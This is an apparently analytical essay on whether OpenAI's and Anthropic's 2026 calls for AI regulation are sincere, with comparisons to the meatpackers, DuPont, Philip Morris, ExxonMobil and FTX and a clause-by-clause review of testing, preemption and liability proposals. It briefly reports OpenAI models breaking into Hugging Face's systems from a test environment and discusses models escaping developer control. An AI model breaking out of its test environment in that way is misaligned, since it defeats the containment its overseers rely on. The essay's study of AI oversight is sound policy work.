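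Critics reply that early warnings could raise money even without a product. In 2014, Elon Musk publicly compared AI research to "summoning the demon," and he was looking for ways to make the technology safer. Altman proposed an AI laboratory to him in May 2015, and OpenAI started that December with $1 billion in pledges from Musk and others, although it received much less in donations. Musk later sued OpenAI and accused Altman of exploiting his fear of AI to win his support. Anthropic also raised its early money largely from people worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on existential risk, led its first investment round in 2021.

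This reply works better against Altman than against Amodei. Altman's blog posts came shortly before he approached a donor who shared the fear, while *Concrete Problems* avoided the frightening scenarios that might have attracted such a donor. Even for Altman, the theory requires that he at least had fundraising in mind when he wrote the posts. He might simply have looked for money among people who agreed with him, as most founders of charities do.

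Musk's lawsuit made many private messages public. In the May 2015 email, Altman told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed better for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new laboratory. These private emails match what he was saying in public, but he was writing to a potential donor and had a reason to please him.

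In January 2016, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, emailed Musk, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He was responding to an argument that publishing the science could help someone careless build an unsafe system. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, "for recruitment purposes". So at least one founder took the danger seriously in private, but was also willing to use the public principle of openness to attract staff while expecting to abandon it.

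In a 2017 entry in his private journal, where he had no donors to impress, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and the line is good evidence that he was thinking about becoming very rich. He may have believed in the danger as well. Musk's lawyers had access to a large number of documents and a strong motive to find private messages in which the founders dismissed their own warnings. None seems to have emerged, which is modest evidence that the founders were sincere, though people who are faking a belief don't necessarily write that down.

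### The employees' letter and the resignations

Employees below the top have less control over their company's message and usually less to gain from it. Many of the 1,178 people who signed the July 2026 appeal *Pacing the Frontier* presumably own shares or options that could lose value in a slowdown, so they had no obvious financial reason to sign.

It wasn't necessarily brave either. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the appeal, so their employees were agreeing with management. Some may have signed because their colleagues did. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September, so even if every signatory had worked there, they would have made up only about 22% of its staff. The letter shows that concern is common inside the industry, but not that most employees share it.

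In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raised concerns about risk. Six of them did not give their names, which they would have had little reason to withhold if they were helping with their employer's publicity.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares, but his willingness to lose them is strong evidence that he meant what he said.

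Other departures are harder to interpret because they also opened opportunities. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within months. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems with Sutskever, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. Both may have been entirely sincere, but by then a researcher who left an AI company over safety could raise money from investors or get a job at a rival.

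Coxon's departure doesn't look like an attempt to help a competitor, since he attacked both of the companies he had worked for. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters at a protest where more than 100 people called for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Some commentators have wondered whether his resignation was part of a campaign to prepare the public for Amodei's September essay, but this seems unlikely, because he kept campaigning against the work that Anthropic describes to investors as central to its business.

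Coxon's testimony supports the view that Anthropic believes its own warnings. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving, according to The State of AI. This is more credible coming from him than from Amodei, because a departing critic has no obvious reason to flatter his former employer. But his testimony also suggests that sincerity can achieve only so much under competition. Infobae compared Coxon's criticisms with Amodei's September essay and found the same diagnosis, point by point, though Amodei would not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

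## What happened when other industries asked to be regulated

Companies asked for rules on their own products long before language models existed, and in several cases outsiders later learned what those companies had said in private. Five cases are especially useful: the Chicago meatpackers in 1906, DuPont and ozone-damaging chemicals, Philip Morris and tobacco regulation, ExxonMobil and a carbon tax, and Sam Bankman-Fried and the regulation of cryptocurrency exchanges.

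These cases are not a fair sample, because most of them are famous for a scandal. Lawsuits forced Philip Morris to release its internal documents, activists secretly recorded an ExxonMobil lobbyist, and Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in a fraud. When a company asks for a reasonable rule and then obeys it, people don't have much reason to search its files. Suppose 100 companies ask for regulation, 30 of them insincerely, and private papers come out for half of the insincere companies and a tenth of the sincere ones. The public would then learn about 15 insincere companies and 7 sincere ones, so about 68% of the known cases would be insincere, compared with 30% of all the companies that asked.

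### The Chicago meatpackers

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the largest meatpackers had wanted the 1906 meat inspection law because it would burden their many small competitors. The usual account is that Congress forced inspection on an unwilling industry after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public.

The packers had a reason to want inspection. Around 1880 Germany and other European countries banned American pork over animal diseases, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, describes how the packers came to see a government stamp as a way to reopen those markets. An 1891 law provided the stamp at taxpayers' expense, and exports had recovered to $114 million by 1900. But the inspectors also condemned diseased animals, which cost the packers money. The packers secretly sold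 some of the condemned meat to Americans, which suggests they wanted the stamp more than the inspection itself.

The stamp also misled customers. Reynolds and Neill (1906), in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, reported to President Theodore Roosevelt that inspectors checked only the animal at slaughter, but packers labelled their cans as if inspectors had examined the contents, and added "Quality guaranteed". In one plant the investigators found a heap of dried-out meat scraps, pigskin and bits of rope, which the man in charge said would become potted ham. An official label on an AI model could similarly mislead people if evaluators tested one version and the developer then changed it.

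Senator Albert Beveridge's bill of 1906 would have extended meat inspection to the whole process and made the packers pay for it. Roosevelt agreed that they should pay, at a cost of no more than 8 cents an animal. He feared that if Congress funded inspection, a later Congress could defeat the law by providing too little money once the public lost interest. The packers' spokesman, Thomas Wilson, told a House committee that they had "no objection" to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". The packers' allies on the committee rewrote the bill. A Reuter dispatch in the Evening Post's *Inspection of Meat* (1906) reported that the committee had agreed to spend $2 million of public money and would not require labels to show when the meat was processed. The final law kept the public funding.

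Newman thinks Kolko overstated his case. He finds that the packers weakened a bill their opponents had started, rather than setting out to create a cartel in 1906. Newman is a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute and otherwise largely agrees with Kolko, so this correction is more persuasive than it would be from a defender of the law. He also reports that the number of packers selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while the profits of Armour, one of the largest, rose from 6% of its net worth to more than 9%. Some of the packers that stopped selling across state lines may have kept selling within their own states.

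Other historians treat the law as a genuine public health measure, and Newman concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat. The law could have done that and also helped the big packers. But businesses do not always get what they lobby for. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap (2004) studied the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which Congress passed in the same year as the meat law. They found that the groups behind the act did not gain as they had expected, because they could not control the agency that enforced it.

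### DuPont and the ozone layer

The DuPont case shows that a self-interested company can help produce a good rule. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US capacity for making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but told Congress it was safe to wait two or three years for more evidence. In 1980 it helped organise a trade association to resist further limits.

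DuPont changed its position in 1986, the year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two DuPont scientists found that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. That September the company announced its support for international limits.

Both the science and the business had changed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) shows that CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

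A company can gain from a ban on its own product. In a hypothetical case, a company makes $5,000 by selling 100 tonnes of a chemical at a profit of 5 cents a kilogram. After a ban, it sells only 40 tonnes of a substitute, but at a profit of 70 cents a kilogram, so it makes $28,000.

DuPont still wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted it done in 10. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by 2000. DuPont preferred it to the stricter American rules it expected otherwise. Six months after the signing, an expert panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

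One of DuPont's managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. That may be true, because management had already worked out the commercial case in 1986. Smith (1998) studied the ethics of DuPont's CFC strategy over two decades and found that the company treated shareholders as its most important stakeholders. David Doniger, an environmental lawyer who had pressed for deeper cuts, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all."

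The rule worked. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and a teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) credits DuPont's phase-out with contributing to the healing of the ozone layer. DuPont gained less than it had planned because Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and scheduled a ban on the most widely used substitute, and electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without buying DuPont's replacement. DuPont's interest helped get the treaty started but did not decide what governments did next.

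DuPont also has a less famous record that is closer to the AI proposals. In 1976 its chief executive, Irving Shapiro, told a senior colleague to help Congress and the EPA draft the Toxic Substances Control Act. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the law as requiring companies to pay for extensive testing of new chemicals before selling them, but it was weaker in practice. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but the agency generally had to find a possible risk before it could order tests, which is hard to do without test results. Their account doesn't show that DuPont put this weakness into the law, but the Act shows that a law can sound like compulsory testing and require little of it. In 1980 DuPont broke with its trade association to support Superfund, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites, but in the same years it was resisting limits on several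 of its own products.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, began to support regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) around 2000. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) drew on the company's internal documents and found that this support was part of a campaign to repair its poor public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. In the company's market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005).

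Philip Morris was sincere in the sense that it wanted a law. It backed a specific bill, which failed in 2004, and kept backing the idea until Congress passed a version in 2009. These documents cast doubt only on its reasons for wanting one.

Philip Morris also had good reason to like the terms. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* noted that the 2004 bill gave the FDA weaker powers over cigarettes than it has over medicines, a difference the public could easily miss. The 2009 law does not let the FDA ban cigarettes outright or require companies to remove all the nicotine. Philip Morris's Marlboro brand already had about 40% of the American market, and rivals such as R.J. Reynolds opposed the law, complaining that limits on advertising would protect the leader. Some of the main anti-smoking groups supported the law anyway, so the coalition looked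 much like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers.

Other health advocates thought the law was a bad bargain. When it passed, *Compromise or Capitulation?* objected that it stopped states from setting their own product standards. The article also predicted years of lawsuits, because the FDA would have to consider matters such as whether a standard was technically achievable or would create demand for smuggled cigarettes. The prediction was right in at least one important case. Congress had ordered picture warnings on cigarette packs, and tobacco companies' legal challenges kept them off for more than a decade.

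Adult smoking in the US fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 12% in 2022. It is hard to know how much the law contributed, because smoking had been falling for decades and Congress more than doubled the federal cigarette tax in 2009. But the law gave the FDA powers that the agency had tried and failed to claim in the 1990s, so the law achieved something even though Philip Morris wanted it.

### ExxonMobil and FTX

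The other two requests never became law. ExxonMobil has supported a tax on carbon dioxide emissions since 2009. In 2021 activists from Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative unit, posed as headhunters and recorded Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. He said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, and that supporting one "gives us a talking point". HuffPost took this as confirmation of many environmentalists' suspicion that ExxonMobil backed an impossible policy to head off more popular ones.

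Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said the remarks did not represent the company's positions, according to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). The company added that McCoy had not helped to develop its climate positions. McCoy also thought he was talking to recruiters, so he may have wanted to sound worldly. But he had been a senior lobbyist at Exxon since 2014, as the House Oversight Committee (2021) noted in a letter to him, so he was in a good position to know how the company used its support for the tax in Washington.

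ExxonMobil might have gained from a carbon tax because it sells natural gas, which emits much less carbon dioxide than coal when burned to generate electricity. The company could have wanted the tax and also found it convenient that Congress would not pass one. Its support committed it to nothing as long as there was no serious bill, and nobody learned what it would have done if one had come close to passing.

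Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, was a driving force behind the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, according to Fortune (2022). FTX collapsed in November 2022. He had been using customers' money to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. When a Vox journalist asked him whether his campaign for regulation had been "pretty much just PR", he replied, "Yeah, just PR", as quoted in CoinMarketCap's *Sam Bankman-Fried Trashes Regulators, Ethics and the Last Shreds of His Reputation*.

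He took this back after Vox published the exchange. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, quoted him as saying that he had been "venting" and had not meant the messages to be public. The original answer was probably too simple. Someone who wanted only publicity could have given speeches and left the details of the bill to others. He probably also wanted influence over who would regulate him and how. Customers needed to know whether their money was safe at FTX, and his bill was not evidence that it was, whether or not the bill would have been good for the public.

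In the debate about AI, the newsletter From the New World describes an "SBF strategy", in which a company asks Congress for aggressive regulation so that it can steer the rules away from itself and towards its competitors. FTX was also a large early investor in Anthropic, but FTX's fraud is not evidence about Anthropic's honesty.

### What separated the cases

| Company | Did it back a specific law? | Did it have a substitute to sell? | Who wrote the rule? | Did its private words and conduct match its public position? |
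|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meatpackers | Yes, once their allies had rewritten it | They didn't need one | A reforming senator, then the packers' allies | Only partly; they praised inspection but had earlier sold condemned meat |
| DuPont | Yes, a treaty | Yes, partly developed | Governments with competing interests | Largely on the science from 1986; less clearly on the money |
| Philip Morris | Yes | It began testing smokeless products in 2006 | Congress, with the company and health groups lobbying | It wanted the law, but partly for reasons it didn't advertise |
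| ExxonMobil | It backed the idea of a tax | Natural gas could replace coal | Nobody, since no law passed | No, if its lobbyist was right |
| FTX | Yes | No | A Senate committee, with his influence | No, by his own account, which he retracted |

Backing a specific law is weak evidence of good faith. It separates ExxonMobil from the rest, but Bankman-Fried did it while misusing customers' money. It shows a company wants something from the law, and it gives outsiders a text they can check.

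Agreement between a company's private views and its public statements doesn't predict good rules either. By 1986, DuPont's public statements broadly matched its scientists' views, but the company had a strong financial motive that it preferred not to discuss. Philip Morris had worse motives, yet the law it supported still gave the FDA useful powers.

Having a substitute mattered more to DuPont than to Philip Morris, because DuPont's new products replaced the ones that did the damage, so it could make money by solving the problem. Philip Morris could test smokeless tobacco and go on selling Marlboro.

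Control over the text of the rules and later changes to them seems to have mattered most. The packers' allies removed the fee from the 1906 bill, and *Compromise or Capitulation?* found much in the tobacco law that would help the industry resist regulation. DuPont, by contrast, had to deal with European competitors, environmental groups, the EPA and Congress. Governments then tightened the rules after the science became clearer. Five cases can't prove that this explains the difference, particularly because DuPont also had the best substitute.

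### How AI is different

The meatpackers insisted that their meat was clean. DuPont defended CFCs for years, but when it accepted that the chemicals were doing serious damage, it announced that it would stop making them. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they continue to build more powerful versions of it.

The nearest precedent is Philip Morris, which by 2000, like the AI companies, was admitting that its product was dangerous and asking the government to regulate it. McDaniel and Malone argue that this let the company present itself as a responsible maker of risky products, and critics could say the same of the AI companies. But Philip Morris admitted the danger only after decades of denial, when the science was settled and it had lost badly in court, whereas Altman and Amodei were discussing the dangers of AI before they had anything to sell.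 Tobacco executives can also avoid the danger by not smoking, while an AI executive who expects human extinction expects to die too, and so has a selfish reason to want a rule that works.

The AI companies have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. A developer can sell a model with better safeguards, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system that is reliably safe, so a law can't require companies to switch to one. A rule that slowed the technology down would cost them sales they have no obvious way to replace. Their support for such a rule would therefore be more impressive than DuPont's, if they still support it when it is about to take effect.

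Independent evidence was also much stronger in DuPont's case. Aircraft flying over Antarctica measured chlorine compounds in the ozone hole, and a panel whose only industry scientist came from DuPont found ozone thinning in the north. Governments therefore didn't have to trust DuPont about how bad the damage was. AI developers still hold much of the evidence about their most advanced models, and legislators would have to write a testing law before they had the independent measurements it is meant to produce.

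## What the terms of the proposals reveal

A call for "independent testing" of AI doesn't show what a company would accept, because the phrase could mean an agency that keeps a dangerous model off the market or a consultant who writes a confidential report for the company that hired him. The Chicago meatpackers also supported federal inspection, but only if someone else paid for it.

A company that wants only to look supervised would call loudly for a law but propose clauses that never constrain it. These would let it choose its own evaluator, keep the results private, release the model even if the evaluator was late, and tell any court that it had complied with federal rules. Each clause would look like a technicality, and few voters would read it. A company that wants real oversight has a reason to avoid such clauses, since its rivals could use the same loopholes.

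Seven questions about a proposal are especially useful for telling sincere companies from insincere ones. Who can block a release? What happens if testing runs late? Who picks and pays the evaluator? What may the evaluator publish? Does the federal law override state laws? Can victims still sue a developer that complied? Does the law cover models that a company uses internally but hasn't released?

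A sincere company might still propose some weak terms. A deadline for testing can keep an understaffed agency from delaying a good product, and a mild bill may be the only one that can pass. A company also risks nothing by proposing a strong clause if Congress is sure to ignore it, as ExxonMobil's lobbyist said of the carbon tax. It is therefore safer to judge a proposal by several clauses together, and to watch how they change when a law becomes more likely.

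### The two proposals of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published their proposals about a week apart and answered the seven questions quite differently.

| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a release? | Nobody. CAISI tests the model and recommends changes. | Possibly an agency or a court. Anthropic lists options for Congress. |
| What if testing runs late? | The developer may release the model without penalty. | A missing or rushed evaluation can be a violation. |
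| Who picks and pays the evaluator? | CAISI does the tests before release. The developer hires an auditor every year. | The developer hires at least one qualified evaluator. Anthropic suggests pooled funding and random assignment. |
| What becomes public? | The developer discloses CAISI's findings and its own response. | The evaluator publishes its own review, including any disagreement. |
| Does it displace state law? | Yes, on the same frontier safety risks. | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals, and then narrowly. |
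| Can victims still sue? | Yes for severe harms, with no "blanket" protection for developers. | Yes. Compliance gives no immunity and no presumption in the developer's favour. |
| Does it cover internal use? | Periodic outside assessments would. The test before release would not. | Risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. |

Anthropic's terms are stricter on most points, but OpenAI's are stricter about who tests a new model and when. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a government body would have to examine the most capable models before the public could use them. Anthropic would require developers to engage an outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment and regularly after that. It didn't tie the review to a release, so a developer could launch a model before the evaluator examined it.

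### Power to stop a release

Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, marked up OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. She asked what it would take to make the blueprint work, leaving aside why OpenAI had written it. She thinks its central weakness is that CAISI's evaluation is compulsory but its conclusions are not binding.

If CAISI found that a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the developer would have to disclose the finding and explain what it had done in response, but could then release the model. Khan compares this to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement. She thinks it would be good enough for most risks, because companies fear embarrassment and lawsuits. It is weakest against catastrophes such as an epidemic, because a lawsuit afterward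 can't reverse the harm.

Khan acknowledges that the clause also has a respectable defence, because it keeps any single official from deciding what a company may publish. Worry about that power was reasonable in June 2026. Ten days after the date on OpenAI's blueprint, export controls forced Anthropic to cut off two of its models. A company would have refused CAISI a veto whether it feared political interference or wanted to act without constraint, so the refusal is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. The duty to disclose bad findings is better evidence, because a company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would have left it out.

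OpenAI may have changed its position since June. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's September requests. This could mean that a model must pass a test before it is deployed, or only that it must take one, as OpenAI proposed in June.

The deadline is harder to defend. If CAISI doesn't finish in time because it lacks staff or computers, the developer may release the model anyway. If CAISI had two teams and each evaluation took one team six weeks, it could complete about 17 a year. If five developers each submitted five models a year, eight of the 25 would be released without a finished evaluation. The real share could be higher, because companies tend to release models in clusters, in response to one another.

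Without any deadline, those eight models would wait in the queue that Sacks warned about. But Khan suggests that Congress could instead allow a time-limited extension when the agency is late, or provide funding that rises with the number of evaluations. She estimates that a House draft implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks the shortage would be of experts, whom the companies can pay much more. A developer that wanted the tests to happen should be glad to support either change. OpenAI's reaction to such an amendment would be better evidence of its sincerity than the original clause.

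Anthropic's June documents differ in how firmly they call for a power to block models. Khan describes Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* as proposing a system like aircraft certification, in which the government can block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. In the framework, which is more tentative, Anthropic writes that there should "ultimately" be a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, offers several possible approaches, and says policymakers could begin with a lighter one. Because a fine can deter, Congress could follow the framework without giving anyone the power to block a model.

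In the main option, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

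The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. One of them, called "cabined discretion", would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Suppose the agency's scientists conclude that a model is dangerous, but the developer and its evaluator conclude that it is safe. Under that restraint, the agency could argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time, but it could do nothing if the evaluator was competent and simply wrong. Congress could omit the restraint and still follow the framework, since Anthropic says the pieces can be "mixed and matched". A company trying to sneak in a weak law would probably have made the restraint a requirement, but a company that considered blocking essential would not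 have made blocking optional.

### Who does the testing, and who designs the test

Under both proposals, developers would hire outside firms for at least some of the checking. Khan raises the usual objection that an auditor paid by the company has a reason to please it. She adds that OpenAI's annual audit would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, not whether its public reports were complete or whether it had blacked out too much. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following rules it wrote itself, even if its reports left out too much.

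Anthropic warns against "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for a lenient assessor. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. It would also bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. But random assignment and pooled funding are only suggestions, so a law based on the proposal could still let the developer choose its evaluator from a list.

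Anthropic was firmer about publication. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then say in a published review whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. It could generally publish anything else that wasn't confidential, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. A company that only wanted to look sincere would be less likely to write this clause than any other in the two proposals, because one hostile review could harm a newly listed company more than a fine.

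Private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, as with the cloud-computing services sold to federal agencies. But Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks the government could assess them directly instead. That might be quicker than building an industry of certified assessors from nothing, and it would avoid the problem of who pays them. Anthropic says that ideally a government agency would be able to do all the assessments itself.

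OpenAI wants CAISI to develop testing methods together with developers, and to rely partly on measurements of recursive self-improvement that the developers supply. Khan considers this the most lasting source of influence in the blueprint, because even a fair statute is in effect an industry regime if it relies on benchmarks written by industry. Some company involvement is unavoidable, since much of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan would have CAISI publish its methods, get independent scientists to validate them, and keep the final say over the text.

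OpenAI's leaders proposed perplexity as a measure in November, but outsiders can't check the company's scores. If CAISI adopted it, a developer could influence when it crossed a threshold by changing how it measured its models' perplexity.

OpenAI also left important terms undefined, such as "severe risk", even though the duties to evaluate models, the protection of whistleblowers and the rules on liability all depend on them. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Such vagueness in a short policy paper doesn't show bad faith, but it means that much of the law's strength would depend on later decisions, and companies would lobby over those too.

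### State law and liability

OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism". States such as California, New York and Illinois have passed or considered similar laws on frontier AI safety. Under the plan, Congress would adopt their common requirements nationally and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Developers would therefore keep most of their existing duties, while gaining a single set of rules and protection from stricter state laws later.

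Under the blueprint, state laws could be preempted years before CAISI can test anything. The compulsory evaluations begin only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", while preemption comes when the federal framework is "in place", which could be the day the president signs it. Khan warns of a gap in which the state laws have gone and the federal system doesn't yet work. She finds that OpenAI specified preemption much more fully than the measurements, thresholds and institutions on which the rest of the plan depends.

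A company might well write the proposal this way without intending the gap, since drafting a preemption clause is easier than inventing a test for loss of control. Congress could close the gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations. OpenAI would lose nothing if the federal system worked as promised.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a proposal made in the same week by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would stop states from regulating how companies build AI systems. Licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, twice as often as OpenAI suggested, with full access to records, staff and systems. A developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The ban on state regulation would expire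 after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the auditing duties would also expire after three years. OpenAI's blueprint mentions no expiry date, though one would give both sides a reason to return and repair the law.

Anthropic took almost the opposite position in June. It said Congress should not displace state law without a federal regime that met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, states should lose only the specific functions that Congress had taken over, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour. This is an expensive request for a company that has to comply with every state's rules, and it is fairly strong evidence that, at least in June, Anthropic did not want a federal law mainly to escape the states.

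The two companies are closer on liability, but their wording differs. Suppose a model passes its federal evaluation and then helps criminals shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital sues. Under Anthropic's terms, the developer could not use its compliance to claim immunity or a presumption that it had behaved properly. OpenAI rules out only "blanket" safe harbours, so Congress could still make compliance a defence against particular claims. OpenAI also speaks of accountability for "severe harms", and one hospital's losses might not count as severe. Khan points out that OpenAI's principle depends on how much damage followed, whereas most liability law is based on how carefully a company behaved.

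Two other requests in the blueprint would benefit established companies. OpenAI wants legal certainty for developers that collaborate on safety, which Khan reads as a request for protection from antitrust law. Existing protections for sharing information about cyberattacks mostly cover narrow technical facts, such as the traces an intruder leaves behind. OpenAI's list includes evaluation methods and best practices, and competitors could use discussions of those to coordinate their releases. In September, though, Altman said companies don't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to act, The Free Press Journal reported.

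OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. That is sensible in itself, but Khan warns that if only a few companies could get an evaluation promptly, the government might buy only from a few incumbents.

### Anthropic's terms in October and November

On October 16 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, relaying a Politico report, describes terms weaker than the framework's in several places. The government could block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

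Obernolte and Trahan use the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, which developers would have to assess and plan for. Anthropic's draft uses them to define when the government may intervene, but also requires the danger to be imminent. If a model could teach someone to make a pathogen over a year, a developer's lawyers could argue that the danger was real but not imminent, and by the time it was imminent, the person might no longer need the model.

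Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act. Developers could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the pay did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic had said in June that a strong federal law might displace rules of this kind. But the draft doesn't seem to meet that condition, because the strongest option in the framework would let an agency impose remedies itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* set the draft beside the company's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". An Anthropic spokesperson told AFP that the draft let the government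 "block or deter dangerous deployments", which is accurate but leaves out how rarely the government could do so.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October and said it did more than other frontier companies had done, though it was weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. He was much harsher by the end of November, when, according to Common Dreams, he said the bill had not tried to do any of the sensible things in Amodei's new essay. That is a little overstated, since the draft did require independent evaluation, but his complaint about the power to block models is right.

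Amodei's November 30 essay reversed most of the October terms. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, under his five principles, the regulator could block the release of a dangerous model and also stop a company from training it or using it internally. Developers would have to assess the risks when they started training a new frontier model and again when they began to use it themselves. Amodei wrote, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

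Covering internal use fills a serious gap. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment, so an evaluation just before release would have come too late. Altman accepted the general point in September, when he said that the industry's older safety policies concentrated on finished models. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. But under OpenAI's June terms, a regulator that found the argument unconvincing could not stop the run.

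Amodei's most novel proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors, and the regulator could extend the wait. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study each model before it influences the next one. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of its own.

The effect of the wait would depend on how fast AI research becomes. Suppose a new model would normally help produce its successor in 120 days. With a 75-day wait, during which older models continue to help, the next generation would take between 120 and 195 days. If automation cut the 120 days to 20, a company could go through about 18 generations in a year without the rule. With the rule, it would be limited to about four if each generation really depended on help from the last. The wait would therefore matter most in the situation that Amodei says he fears, and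 it could be very expensive for a company that has told investors self-improvement is central to its plans.

But the rule would limit the number of steps, not their size. A company could also try to spread a large improvement over several models, none of which counted as much more capable than the last. The regulator would have to measure the total change since the last full wait.

Amodei's fifth principle would let the regulator halt the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safety and security measures. Congress would have to decide where to set the levels, who would measure models against them and how quickly a company could appeal. Amodei offered an outline, and drafting could weaken it as much as the October bill weakened the June framework.

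The changes between June and November have several plausible explanations. The October draft may have been written for a Congress that Anthropic expected to reject anything stronger, or Anthropic's lobbyists may have wanted less than its chief executive did. Amodei may also have changed his mind as the number of incidents grew. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that sweeping Democratic victories in November's midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely, so a company that only wanted to look good could have been adjusting to the new majority. The November terms still deserve more credit than they would have in June, because a company takes a greater risk by proposing strong rules when Congress might pass them.

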